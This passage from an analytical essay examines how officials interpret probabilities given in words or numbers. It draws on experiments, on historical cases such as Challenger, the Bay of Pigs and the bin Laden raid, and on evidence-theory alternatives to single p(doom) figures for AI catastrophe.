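|---|---|---|
| 208 officials, National War College | all the stories | −0.10 |
| The same officials | the rescue story with middling odds | −0.92 |
| 199 officials, Air University | the rescue story with middling odds | −0.81 |
| 1,458 online participants | all the stories | −0.45 |
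| The same online participants | the rescue story with middling odds | −0.98 |

Contrary to the first prediction, numbers did not make any group more eager to act. At Air University they lowered average support from 5.33 to 4.52, about half a standard deviation. The evidence of an overall effect among the War College officials is much weaker. A difference of 0.10 or more would turn up about half the time even if the format had no effect, and the data fit anything from a drop of about 0.4 to a rise of about 0.2. This is good evidence that numbers did not make these officials much more eager, but poor evidence that they made them more cautious in general. The large effects among officials all come from one scenario, and the War College officials' support for the drone strike and the aid plan hardly changed.

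The second prediction, that numbers would raise support when the odds were good, also failed. Numbers lowered support most when the odds were middling. The third result was the opposite of what was predicted. At Air University, support for waiting rose from 3.14 with words to 4.11 with numbers, and the other groups also became more willing to wait.

Friedman and colleagues also asked participants how confident they felt about their decisions, to check whether the numbers had simply confused them. People who saw numbers were slightly more confident, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing for relief. If a percentage had eased officials' discomfort with thin evidence, they should have felt more confident and seen less need to wait. Instead, their confidence barely changed and they wanted to wait longer. But someone can feel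 uneasy and confident at once, so this result doesn't rule out relief.

### Were the numbers simply worse news?

Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers lowered support. Officials may have thought about the risks more carefully, or they may dislike basing decisions on numerical judgements. The words and the numbers may also simply have described different missions.

The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into seven equal parts and assigned each of seven phrases the middle of its part, rounded to the nearest 5%, so "unlikely" became 35%. But for what people usually mean by such phrases, they used a 1990 review by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz, in which "unlikely" comes out at 16%, "likely" at 69% and "very likely" at 85%. The difference matters in the rescue story with middling odds. Officials who read numbers learned that the raid had a 0.65 × 0.80 = 52% chance of success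 and a 35% chance of hurting civilians. Officials who read the words in the usual way would have imagined a 59% chance of success and a 16% chance of hurting civilians. Anyone might support the second mission more, because its odds are plainly better.

Participants saw the seven phrases in order along a scale, which may have led some to space the meanings evenly. But if the words made the odds seem better than the percentages did, we can't conclude from the experiment that percentages by themselves make officials cautious. Nor can we rule out that the numbers made the plan seem more rigorous than it was, but that the worse odds outweighed this effect. This matters less for choosing between words and numbers in practice, because officials will act on whatever impression they get. "Unlikely" may have led some of them to underestimate the danger to civilians.

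Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, gave 200 British adults lottery tickets that could win 200 pence. They described the chance of winning either as a percentage or in the phrases that climate scientists use, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Each person named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. The computer then made a random offer, and the ticket sold only if the offer beat that price, so people did best by naming what the ticket was worth to them. Afterwards, the people who had read words said what number they thought each phrase stood for, so the researchers could compare those who had translated a phrase correctly with those who had seen the number.

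People valued tickets with medium and high chances of winning less when those chances were described in words, even if they had translated the phrases correctly. In the rescue story, by contrast, words made officials more willing to take the gamble. Bodenberger and Thommes attribute the lower values to ambiguity aversion, since a person who guesses that "likely" means 75% still can't be sure of it. Numbers therefore made people more willing to rely on a gamble, much as in the first of the three predictions. Here they were right to do so, because the experimenters knew each ticket's chance of winning. Intelligence analysts don't have that knowledge, a fact stated in both versions of the rescue story.

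### When officials supply the number

Officials also have to give probabilities themselves, as Lina Khan did on the podcast. In their second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the War College officials and 1,561 online participants to judge 35 statements about world affairs. Thirty were factual, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts. Half the participants answered in percentages, and the other half chose one of the seven phrases.

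The researchers compared the two groups' Brier scores. To be fair to people who could use only seven phrases, they sorted the percentages into the same seven bands and gave every answer in a band the same value. Officials who answered in percentages scored 14% worse than officials who used words. Among online participants, the gap was 11%. Other ways of translating the phrases shrank the officials' gap to as little as 6%.

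Officials using percentages were overconfident. The officials' answers were on average 26 points away from 50% when they used numbers and 19 points away when they used words. Weak performers accounted for most of the gap in accuracy, which fell from 14% to 5% without the worst quarter of officials and was not significant among the better half. Part of the effect may come from the scale, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who is fairly sure can easily write 95%, but may hesitate to tick "almost certainly" when "very likely" is next to it.

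The study therefore gives some support to each side. Officials who read percentages were no more reckless, and often more careful, but those who wrote percentages overstated what they knew. An official who thinks AI disaster is improbable, and would otherwise say "unlikely", might be tempted to say 1% or even zero when pressed for a number.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) has since reported far more judgements of this kind. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners while they were studying at four defence colleges. They made 63,130 judgements about more than 250 questions. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they said 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of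 the time. About two thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

The officials who used words were overconfident too. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and Friedman concludes that his findings don't depend on whether officials use words or numbers. This is compatible with the 2017 experiment, in which numbers made officials more overconfident. That experiment measured the difference between the two formats, while Friedman asked whether officials are overconfident in both, and they can be overconfident in both but somewhat more so with numbers. His own figures fit this. Officials who said 95%, which is how the earlier study translated "almost certain", were right 62% of the time. Both groups were so overconfident that the gap between them hardly matters to his argument.

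The two studies also share participants. The officials in the second 2017 experiment came from the National War College in 2015, and Friedman's dataset includes a War College class that took the same survey that year. The papers' agreement on this point therefore comes partly from counting the same people twice.

Friedman also found that officials are biased towards saying that things are true. He asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such pairs, they added up to 110%. The same bias might inflate p(doom) estimates, because people are usually asked for the chance of catastrophe, not the chance of avoiding it. Nobody has tested whether the bias works the same way when an unbiased estimate would be close to zero,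 where an extra five points would be larger than the estimate itself.

A random subset of officials in the study spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a chart showing this. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not read it. Lower scores are better, and the improvement came almost entirely from giving less extreme answers.

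Friedman advises officials to treat their own 90% as closer to 60% and their own 10% as closer to 40%, and to correct other people's advice in the same way. This is sensible for his survey questions, many of which had an opposite version that was true whenever they were false. Applying the same correction to Hinton's 10% would raise it to near 40%, and it would greatly raise the superforecasters' 0.38% too. The survey shows that officials are too sure about things that are true about half the time, but it doesn't show how they should adjust an estimate for an event that has never happened.

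### The climate negotiators' second guess

Officials usually already have an opinion when they read a forecast. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) reports a study of 217 policymakers at the UN climate conference in Paris, where Berger and Bosetti also ran their urn experiment. More than half were active negotiators, and eight were heads of delegation.

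The researchers first asked for the chance that the world would warm by less than 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C, or more than 4°C by 2100. Exactly one of these must happen, so the four probabilities should add up to 100%. Only 18% of the policymakers gave probabilities that did, and the researchers rescaled the rest. The policymakers' median estimate for staying below 2°C was 8%, although the conference they were attending committed the world to staying "well below" that level.

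Next, the policymakers saw the major climate models' forecast for an emissions path based on countries' pledges, and answered again for that path. Only 19% adopted the forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% changed none of their answers. Overall, the policymakers' second answers were closer to their first answers than to the forecast. A comparison group of 140 European business students, who had started with similar beliefs, moved further towards the forecast, and 25% adopted it.

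The policymakers were more confident in their first answers than the students, which may explain part of the difference. Active negotiators changed their answers least, though their confidence did not predict how much they changed them. They may have been wary of departing from their countries' official positions. Bosetti and colleagues suggest another possible reason in a preprint of the paper. Some experienced people who were asked to assume a certain path for emissions may have answered an easier question, whether the world would follow that path.

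Officials can also have good reason not to adopt a forecast fully. According to the preprint, adopting the models' forecast was the rational choice for anyone without private knowledge of how good the models were. But the published version grants that people who knew about the controversies over the forecasts could reasonably give more weight to their own views. This reason is much stronger for AI, since every official who has heard Hubinger's estimate can find another expert who thinks it absurd.

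The researchers showed policymakers the warming forecast in three ways: as an average with a range, as the same range with the outlying models marked, or with a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw every dot gave answers closer to the forecast for three of the four bands of warming, and the three charts were rated about equally credible. If officials mainly wanted a tidy answer, the chart that showed the most disagreement should have persuaded them least. But the climate models share a good deal of physics, and their dots covered a few degrees, while a chart of p(doom)s would have dots at nearly zero and nearly 100%.

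The choice of chart made no difference for the students, so an experiment on students alone would have missed what worked for the policymakers. This is a reason to be careful with the many studies of how people respond to numbers that use students or online volunteers.

Given the Paris results, the Pentagon's response to the September warnings looks ordinary. People who hold a settled view with an institution behind it tend to keep most of that view when given a forecast, even a good one. If a bare percentage misleads officials, it probably misleads those who have not yet thought about AI more than those who have spent years on it.

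### What people hear in "unlikely"

People can badly misread warnings given in words, which is a problem for critics who prefer them to numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, uses a fixed set of phrases with official meanings, such as "very likely" for at least 90% and "unlikely" for at most 33%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study in which almost 11,000 people, in 25 samples and 17 languages, read eight sentences from the reports and gave the probability they thought each one meant. In every sample, people placed the phrases closer to 50% than the scientists had intended.

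Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Adding the official range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", doubled the share of people who understood the most extreme phrases correctly, but many still got them wrong. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of readings matched the official meaning without the numbers and 40% with them. Budescu argues that the panel's definitions are partly to blame, because its ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrower and more extreme than everyday usage, and he recommends changing them.

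An official who reads that AI is "very unlikely" to cause extinction will probably imagine a higher chance than the writer had in mind, as readers do with other verbal descriptions of improbable events. So a scientist who puts the risk at 0.4%, but writes "very unlikely" for fear of sounding too precise, may alarm the official more than the figure would have.

The choice of phrase also affects trust. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) ran eight experiments with 4,150 people, comparing negative phrases such as "unlikely", which the IPCC recommends for improbable outcomes, with positive ones such as "a small probability". People thought that scientists agreed less about an outcome and had weaker evidence for it when it was described with a negative phrase than with a positive phrase for the same chance. The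 difference remained after the researchers controlled for people's politics and beliefs about climate change. An official could dismiss an "unlikely" AI catastrophe as fringe science but take "a small probability" of one seriously.

The official vocabularies also distinguish poorly between small probabilities. In the intelligence scale that Friedman and colleagues used, the lowest phrase, "remote", covers 0 to 14%, so it would apply to Hinton's 10%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the public's 1 in 30 million. The IPCC's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0 to 1%, which excludes Hinton's estimate but still includes the other two. The differences between these estimates are large enough to decide whether an expensive precaution makes sense.

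Bodenberger and Thommes review studies which found that people prefer to give probabilities in words and to receive them in numbers, which helps explain why the vocabularies persist. Words give the speaker the protection that Tetlock described, while the person making the decision wants something definite. On this account, an official who asks an AI researcher for a percentage is doing what people normally do when someone else holds the information.

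### From a raid to an extinction

No published study appears to have given officials a p(doom), in words or numbers, and recorded their responses. Kestin and Soares came closest with their Harvard audience, but those people had chosen to attend, their median estimate was about 50% before the talk, and they heard a whole talk rather than just a number. Any prediction of how a senator would react to Hubinger's 10% has to rely on evidence about hostages, lottery tickets and climate models, which are very different cases.

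Most published p(doom)s are much lower than the probabilities in the rescue story, which ran from 35% to 95% and could make a mission look good or bad depending on where in that range they fell. In Bodenberger and Thommes' lottery experiment, whether the chance of winning was given in words or numbers made a clear difference only when that chance was medium or high, and there was no such effect at 1% or 25%. Christiano's "coin flip" for a takeover is about the only well-known estimate that falls well within the range these experiments covered.

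The officials also trusted their source, or at least had no reason not to. Both versions of the rescue story presented the unanimous view of the US intelligence community. Hubinger, by contrast, works for a company that was weeks away from going public, and Axios notes that some people saw his post as fear marketing. A legislator who wants to discount him can cite an expert who disagrees, and Berger and Bosetti's urn experiment suggests that experts who contradict each other do little to reassure policymakers.

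A colonel who has seen raids succeed and fail can judge whether 65% sounds right for a tip about a compound. Nobody has that experience with AI catastrophe, so officials have little to check an estimate against and must either accept or reject it. The climate negotiators had strong opinions of their own and revised them only partly. Many legislators had not thought about AI extinction before September 2026, so they are more like the business students, or even easier to persuade.

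Officials may also misunderstand which event a percentage refers to. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic harm" within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it involved either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. An official who sees "10%" and "catastrophic" both in this study and in a news story about Hubinger could easily conclude that 272 experts agree with Hubinger about extinction. The study is more useful for comparing the experts' estimates with and without practical countermeasures. Even with countermeasures, the estimated chance of catastrophic harm stayed above 5% for every kind of risk and above 10% for several, including weapons and cyberattacks.

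Finally, it is unclear what caution means for AI. In the rescue story, acting was the gamble and waiting was the careful choice, and numbers made the Air University officials more inclined to wait. With AI, carrying on as before is a gamble if the risk is real, and restricting the technology has drawbacks if it isn't. An official who becomes warier of gambles on seeing 10% might vote to slow AI development, while one who becomes more willing to wait for information might postpone that vote. Both responses could be called cautious and both fit what Friedman and colleagues found, so we can't tell from their experiment which one a p(doom) would encourage.

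## Have official probabilities misled decision-makers before?

The officials in the hostage experiment knew that nobody would die if they chose badly. Governments have also relied on probabilities, or on words used in their place, when lives depended on the choice. Investigators and historians have closely studied four American cases, two about dangerous machines and two about military operations, and recorded what advisers meant and what readers understood.

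### One in 5 billion

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began studying the danger from nuclear power stations. It could not estimate the risk by counting accidents, because even by 1975 American reactors of the usual type had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. So a team of 60 people, directed by the MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, spent three years calculating the risk from the probabilities of individual failures. They drew event trees, which start from a failure such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works, and fault trees, which trace the ways each system could break down. They multiplied the probabilities along a branch to get the chance of that accident.

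The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor safety in January 1975, published the *Reactor Safety Study* that October with a short Executive Summary. One table compares a person's yearly chances of dying in different kinds of accident: 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million for lightning, and 1 in 5 billion for accidents at 100 reactors. According to notes under the summary's graphs, the reactor probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way. The graphs also count only people who die soon after an accident, according to a footnote, not those who die later of cancer. The commission's press release repeated the 1 in 5 billion figure and quoted the chairman calling the report "soundly based and impressive work".

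Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the commission with misgivings about the study, particularly its summary. In 1977 the commission appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that the margins of error were too narrow. Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which made the risk look bigger. It had also dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once, and this made the risk look smaller. If two pumps each fail independently one time in 1,000, both fail one time in a million. But if a fire also knocks out both pumps one time in 10,000, the chance of losing both is about 100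 times higher.

Lewis's group still thought the method sound and wanted the commission to use it more. The group's harshest criticism was that the Executive Summary described the report poorly. The public and policymakers read the summary far more than any other part. Lewis told the commission that it was written as a public statement that reactors were safe.

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew any past endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary and said that it did not regard the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. It did not reject the study or its method. Staff could still use the probabilities to compare reactor designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. Comparisons between reactors and other dangers had to mention the wide uncertainty and the difficulty of trusting estimates far below what experience could support. Even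 if each reactor had a 1% chance of melting its fuel in any year, there would be about a 13% chance of no meltdown in 200 reactor-years, so the case for a much smaller chance depended on the study's event and fault trees.

None of this shows that 1 in 5 billion was too small. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends the study's numerical results against Lewis, concludes that the study's average was probably 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow. If that is right, the summary made reactors look more dangerous than they were and gave readers too much confidence in the figure.

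It is also hard to find a decision that went wrong because of the summary. Lewis's group said that people had misused the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable, and the commission told its staff to find out which licensing decisions had relied on it. The clearer problem was that the commission neglected a useful part of the study. Rasmussen's team had found that small coolant leaks, disturbances that force a shutdown, and human error contributed substantially to the risk. Someone who remembered only the study's 1 in 5 billion figure would not have known this. Lewis's group complained that the commission's priorities did not reflect these findings. Ten weeks after the commission's statement, all three causes combined at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open after a shutdown, operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water, and about half of the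 reactor's core melted.

### One in 100,000

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At 1 in 100,000, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

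The engineers disagreed about the main engines. Those at the manufacturer put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. After Challenger was lost, Feynman asked three engineers and a manager to write down their own estimates for the engines (Feynman 1987). The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote "Cannot quantify", then claimed 100% confidence, and gave 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him.

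Records of past failures pointed to the higher risk. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket launches, and thought that with great care the rate might fall to about 1 in 100. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* reports that a federal safety panel used data from 1,903 solid-fuel rocket launches to put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000. Panel members had told NASA before the accident that the data could not support a figure as low as 1 in 100,000.

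NASA managers presented a target as an estimate when they put the space shuttle's chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress that the figure was a "design objective" based on engineering judgement instead of calculation. He said NASA had tried calculating the risk for the Apollo moon missions but threw the study away because the results were so pessimistic. Managers also gave the same figure for the boosters and for the engines. The three figures are hard to reconcile, because a failure in either the boosters or the engines could destroy the shuttle.

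The shuttle's flight record gave little reason to prefer either estimate until Challenger was lost. All 24 earlier flights had succeeded, which was almost certain if the risk per flight was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, but also 79% likely if it was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated. A loss within the first 25 flights had a 22% chance on the engineers' estimate and a 0.025% chance on the managers'. By the time NASA retired the shuttles in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights.

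However, there is little sign that the estimate of 1 in 100,000 led to the fatal launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. The temperature was 29°F, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. Officials had for some time been treating past successes as proof that the seals were safe. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal by a third of its radius. Because a test seal had failed only when cut through a full radius, officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. The safety factor was misleading and helped to justify the fatal launch, but it wasn't a probability.

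The 1 in 100,000 figure did appear in other arguments. Ullian told Feynman that senior NASA officials had used it to argue against fitting the shuttle with explosive charges that would let ground staff destroy it if it was falling on a city. Feynman thought the figure's worst effect was to encourage ordinary citizens, such as the teacher Christa McAuliffe, to fly as if the shuttle were an airliner.

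He could not tell whether the managers believed their figure or gave it to protect their funding. He later suggested that they preferred not to hear about the engineers' difficulties, because this let them be "honest" when they asked Congress for money. Those managers found the figure comfortable because bad news would have threatened the programme, not because they were uneasy about an open question.

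### A fair chance

In early 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to evaluate a CIA plan to land a force of Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. They concluded in a memorandum of 3 February that "timely execution of this plan has a fair chance of ultimate success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the memorandum, told the historian Peter Wyden in the 1970s that the chiefs had privately put the chance at about 30%, and that they expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good".

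*War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how differently people read the phrase "fair chance". Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recalled taking it as a warning. General David Shoup, who as head of the Marine Corps was close to the chiefs' discussions, thought that the plan should have worked. The CIA quoted the phrase in support of the invasion, and Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed it. The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Friedman and colleagues note that in 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

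The sentence containing the phrase made it easy to misread. It begins "Despite the shortcomings pointed out in the assessment", and few people would expect a prediction of failure to follow. The paragraph before it gives a "favorable assessment" of the chance of early military success. But the memorandum also says that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, and that without them the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. A reader who took in those conditions would have understood the risk without knowing what "fair" meant. Like the phrase, a figure of 30% on its own would have omitted them.

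The story is a weaker argument for numbers than it first appears. The 30% figure depends on what Gray remembered more than 15 years after the operation failed, when he had good reason to remember doubts. The chiefs were also judging a different plan, which the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* describes as a February proposal to land near the port of Trinidad. The CIA later moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, an inquiry after the defeat heard that the chiefs had spent about an hour on the alternatives to Trinidad. A precise figure for Trinidad might have reassured or discouraged Kennedy about the Bay of Pigs plan, even though it didn't apply to that plan.

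It is also unclear whether a figure of 30% would have stopped him. McNamara supported the invasion, and he told the same inquiry that he had known the chiefs thought the plan was unlikely to work but still considered it the best opportunity the country would get to remove Castro.

### Fifty-fifty

By April 2011 intelligence analysts had spent months studying a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where a tall man who never left the premises might be Osama bin Laden. President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that the man was bin Laden. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said about 60%. Others reportedly said 70% or 80%, and "red teams", whose job was to argue against the main view, went as low as 30% or 40%.

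Obama said at the time that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and later that the estimates had "disguised uncertainty". NPR's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* replays a television interview from a week after the bin Laden raid, in which he called it "a 55-45 situation". In other accounts, he called it a coin flip.

That summary kept the most important point, that the man might not be bin Laden and a raid might achieve nothing. It also prevented one confident analyst's 95% from settling the matter. But it left out who had given which estimate. A red team's 30% mostly reflects its instructions, and Morell told Obama that he had deliberately lowered his own figure because the agency had been so wrong about Iraq's weapons. Lowering his 60% to 50% because of Iraq would have counted the same mistake twice. Friedman told NPR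 that Obama had in effect given most weight to the least credible estimates. Averaging the confident analyst's 95%, Morell's 60%, 75% for the middle group and 35% for the red teams gives about 66%, which is much closer than 50% to the 65% that Friedman would have reported.

Calling the odds "fifty-fifty" also confuses disagreement with even odds. Advisers whose estimates ranged from 30% to 95% were unsure, but as a group they thought the man was probably bin Laden. Nor does "fifty-fifty" indicate whether waiting would help. According to Friedman, the agencies had watched the compound for about nine months and reviewed the intelligence some 40 times, so another month would probably have changed little.

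The loss did not harm the decision, because Obama approved the raid at what he thought were roughly even odds and would have had more reason to approve it at 65%. The loss would have mattered if he had required, say, a 60% chance before sending troops into Pakistan. The troops found bin Laden, but this is only weak evidence of whose estimate was best, since the highest estimate of the chance that he was there was less than three times the red teams' estimate.

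### Which cases resemble p(doom)?

The four cases went wrong for different reasons, and most of them have a rough counterpart in the argument about AI.

| Case | What officials received | What went wrong | Nearest match in the AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors, 1975 | 1 in 5 billion, with the margin of error in notes | readers lost the caveats | the headline that gave Christiano's rough comparison as "about 10%" |
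| Shuttle, before 1986 | 1 in 100,000 | the number was far too small | no well-known figure |
| Bay of Pigs, 1961 | "a fair chance" | readers understood a vague word differently | Christiano's "high risk", before he added "a coin flip" |
| Bin Laden, 2011 | estimates from 30% to 95% | one figure replaced a disagreement | survey medians |

The bin Laden discussion is the closest match to p(doom). It concerned a single case, the estimates were personal judgements, and the decision-maker wanted one number. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, later dismissed the percentages as "all subjective judgment", which is what many critics say about p(doom). But Obama's advisers had a much easier task, because they were looking at the same intelligence, their estimates differed by a factor of about three, and they learned the answer from the raid. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament,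 the AI experts' final median of 3% summarised answers that mostly ranged from one in a thousand to near certainty. Reducing that spread to one figure loses far more information than Obama did by calling the odds a coin flip.

The reactor study's caveats disappeared, as those of p(doom) estimates do, but its number came from published trees that critics could examine. Lewis's group found the calculations very hard to follow, but could still say that the treatment of common-cause failures was poor and the data thin. A bare p(doom) gives critics no calculations to check. The commission was also able to send the review to every known recipient of the study, and ordered that nobody should receive the summary without it in future, but nobody can do the same for a p(doom) in a news headline.

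The shuttle is the case least like AI, because engineers had thousands of rocket launches to draw on. NASA also had a strong interest in a low figure. AI companies have a similar interest in reassuring the public, but the best-known estimates from their staff are high, and people usually suspect them of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful.

These cases can't show how often probabilities mislead officials. People remember them because something went badly wrong or made a dramatic story, while few people write about forecasts that officials understood and used sensibly. Friedman opens his book with the Bay of Pigs and bin Laden because he wants officials to reason more carefully about probability, and comparing the two helps him make that case. A fair estimate would need a random sample of official decisions, including routine ones, with a record of what each reader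 thought the probability meant.

The reactor and shuttle figures made a danger look negligible, and the people who published them wanted the public to feel safe. Most published p(doom)s instead make AI look more dangerous than people had assumed, so a reader who trusts one too much is likely to become too worried. But a low estimate, such as the AI forecasting programs' "under 0.5%" by 2030, could reassure an official much as 1 in 5 billion did. That estimate is harder to support than it looks, because a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the chance is so small, just as 24 safe flights were. If Hinton's 10% to 20% is far too high, though, governments that act on it could give up useful technology for nothing.

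## What could be stated instead of one percentage?

When President Obama asked how likely it was that the man in Abbottabad was bin Laden, his advisers gave him figures from 30% to 95%. He could also have asked how strong the evidence was that the man was bin Laden, and how strong it was that he was someone else. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) wants policymakers to ask these two extra questions of anyone who gives them a probability of AI catastrophe. Others prefer ranges, ratings of the evidence, forecasts that depend on a stated condition, or planning methods that need no agreed probability.

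An alternative is worth the trouble if readers learn more from it than from a percentage and it doesn't give them the same false impression that the question is settled.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn's method comes from evidence theory, which the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book. "Belief" in a claim is the strength of the evidence for it. "Plausibility" is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. For the half-hidden die, with one star and two blanks showing, your belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6. The probability is 1/3 if the hidden sides have the same mix of stars and blanks as the visible ones.

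Lohn writes this as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, as in the die's triplet, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I.

Lohn converts a triplet to a probability with the formula p = C/(C + N), which correctly gives 1/3 for the die. So many triplets share one probability. The worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's long argument about AI typically said 25%, which fits any triplet whose N is three times its C. One is [0.25, 0.75, 0], for a person who claims to know everything relevant and sees one chance in four of catastrophe. This person's belief and plausibility are both 25%. Another is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], for a person who knows almost nothing, whose belief is 0.1% and whose plausibility is 99.7%.

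The sceptics in that argument said 0.1%, yet Lohn shows that they could have had the same belief in catastrophe as the worried group. If the sceptics' triplet was [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's was [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], the groups disagreed only about the case against catastrophe. Their stated reasons make this unlikely. The worried group pointed out that more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The worried group therefore probably saw more evidence for catastrophe as well, though nobody asked the questions that would have confirmed this.

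The formula is the weakest part of the proposal. When N is 0, it gives C/C, which is 1 however small C is. Lohn suggests that the worried group may have meant [0.25, 0, 0.75], with some evidence for catastrophe and none against, but the formula turns that into a 100% probability of catastrophe. For complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], it gives 0/0, which has no value. The formula leaves out I, so when ignorance is high, the result depends on the ratio between two small amounts of evidence. If the person at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] found a little more evidence for catastrophe, moving to [0.004, 0.003, 0.993], their probability would jump from 25% to 57%.

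The researcher Philippe Smets proposed another convention, which splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. This gives about 42% for the star, 62.5% for [0.25, 0, 0.75] and roughly 50% for anyone who knows almost nothing. Because two reasonable conventions give such different answers, a listener can't work back from someone's 25% to their view of the evidence and has to ask.

### Combining two experts

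Officials usually hear from more than one expert, so Lohn also explains how to combine triplets. In the standard courtroom illustration, Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury has 80% belief in his guilt but no belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness might still have accused the right man.

Two AI experts might be 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the other 85% and 80% stand for evidence against it, multiplying the experts' figures gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, the sum of 0.15 × 0.8 and 0.85 × 0.2. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other figures by 0.71 so that they sum to 1, which gives [0.042, 0.958,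 0].

If the 85% and 80% represent ignorance instead, the experts do not conflict, and both rules give the same high figures. Lohn also considers an official who accepts that the experts see evidence against catastrophe but thinks each expert is only 30% reliable.

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | either | 32% | 100% |
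| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Estimates of 15% and 20% from two experts can correctly combine to 4.2%, wrong as that seems, if each expert has separate evidence and 50% is the natural starting point. Each expert's evidence then lowers the probability from 50%. Few people would start at 50% for the end of humanity, though. If both experts had started at 1%, and separate evidence had raised one to 15% and the other to 20%, their combined probability would be about 81%. AI experts mostly read the same arguments, and for that case Lohn recommends a third method, logarithmic pooling, which gives a result between the two experts' figures.

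The choice of rule matters most when experts flatly contradict each other. Suppose an official combines Yampolskiy's 99.99% with an equally confident optimist's 0.01%, and neither expert admits any ignorance. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 50%, a plausibility of 50% and no ignorance, which is the mistake Obama made when he called the odds fifty-fifty. Yager's rule gives a belief of 0.01% and a plausibility of 99.99%, which reflects what the official knows far more accurately.

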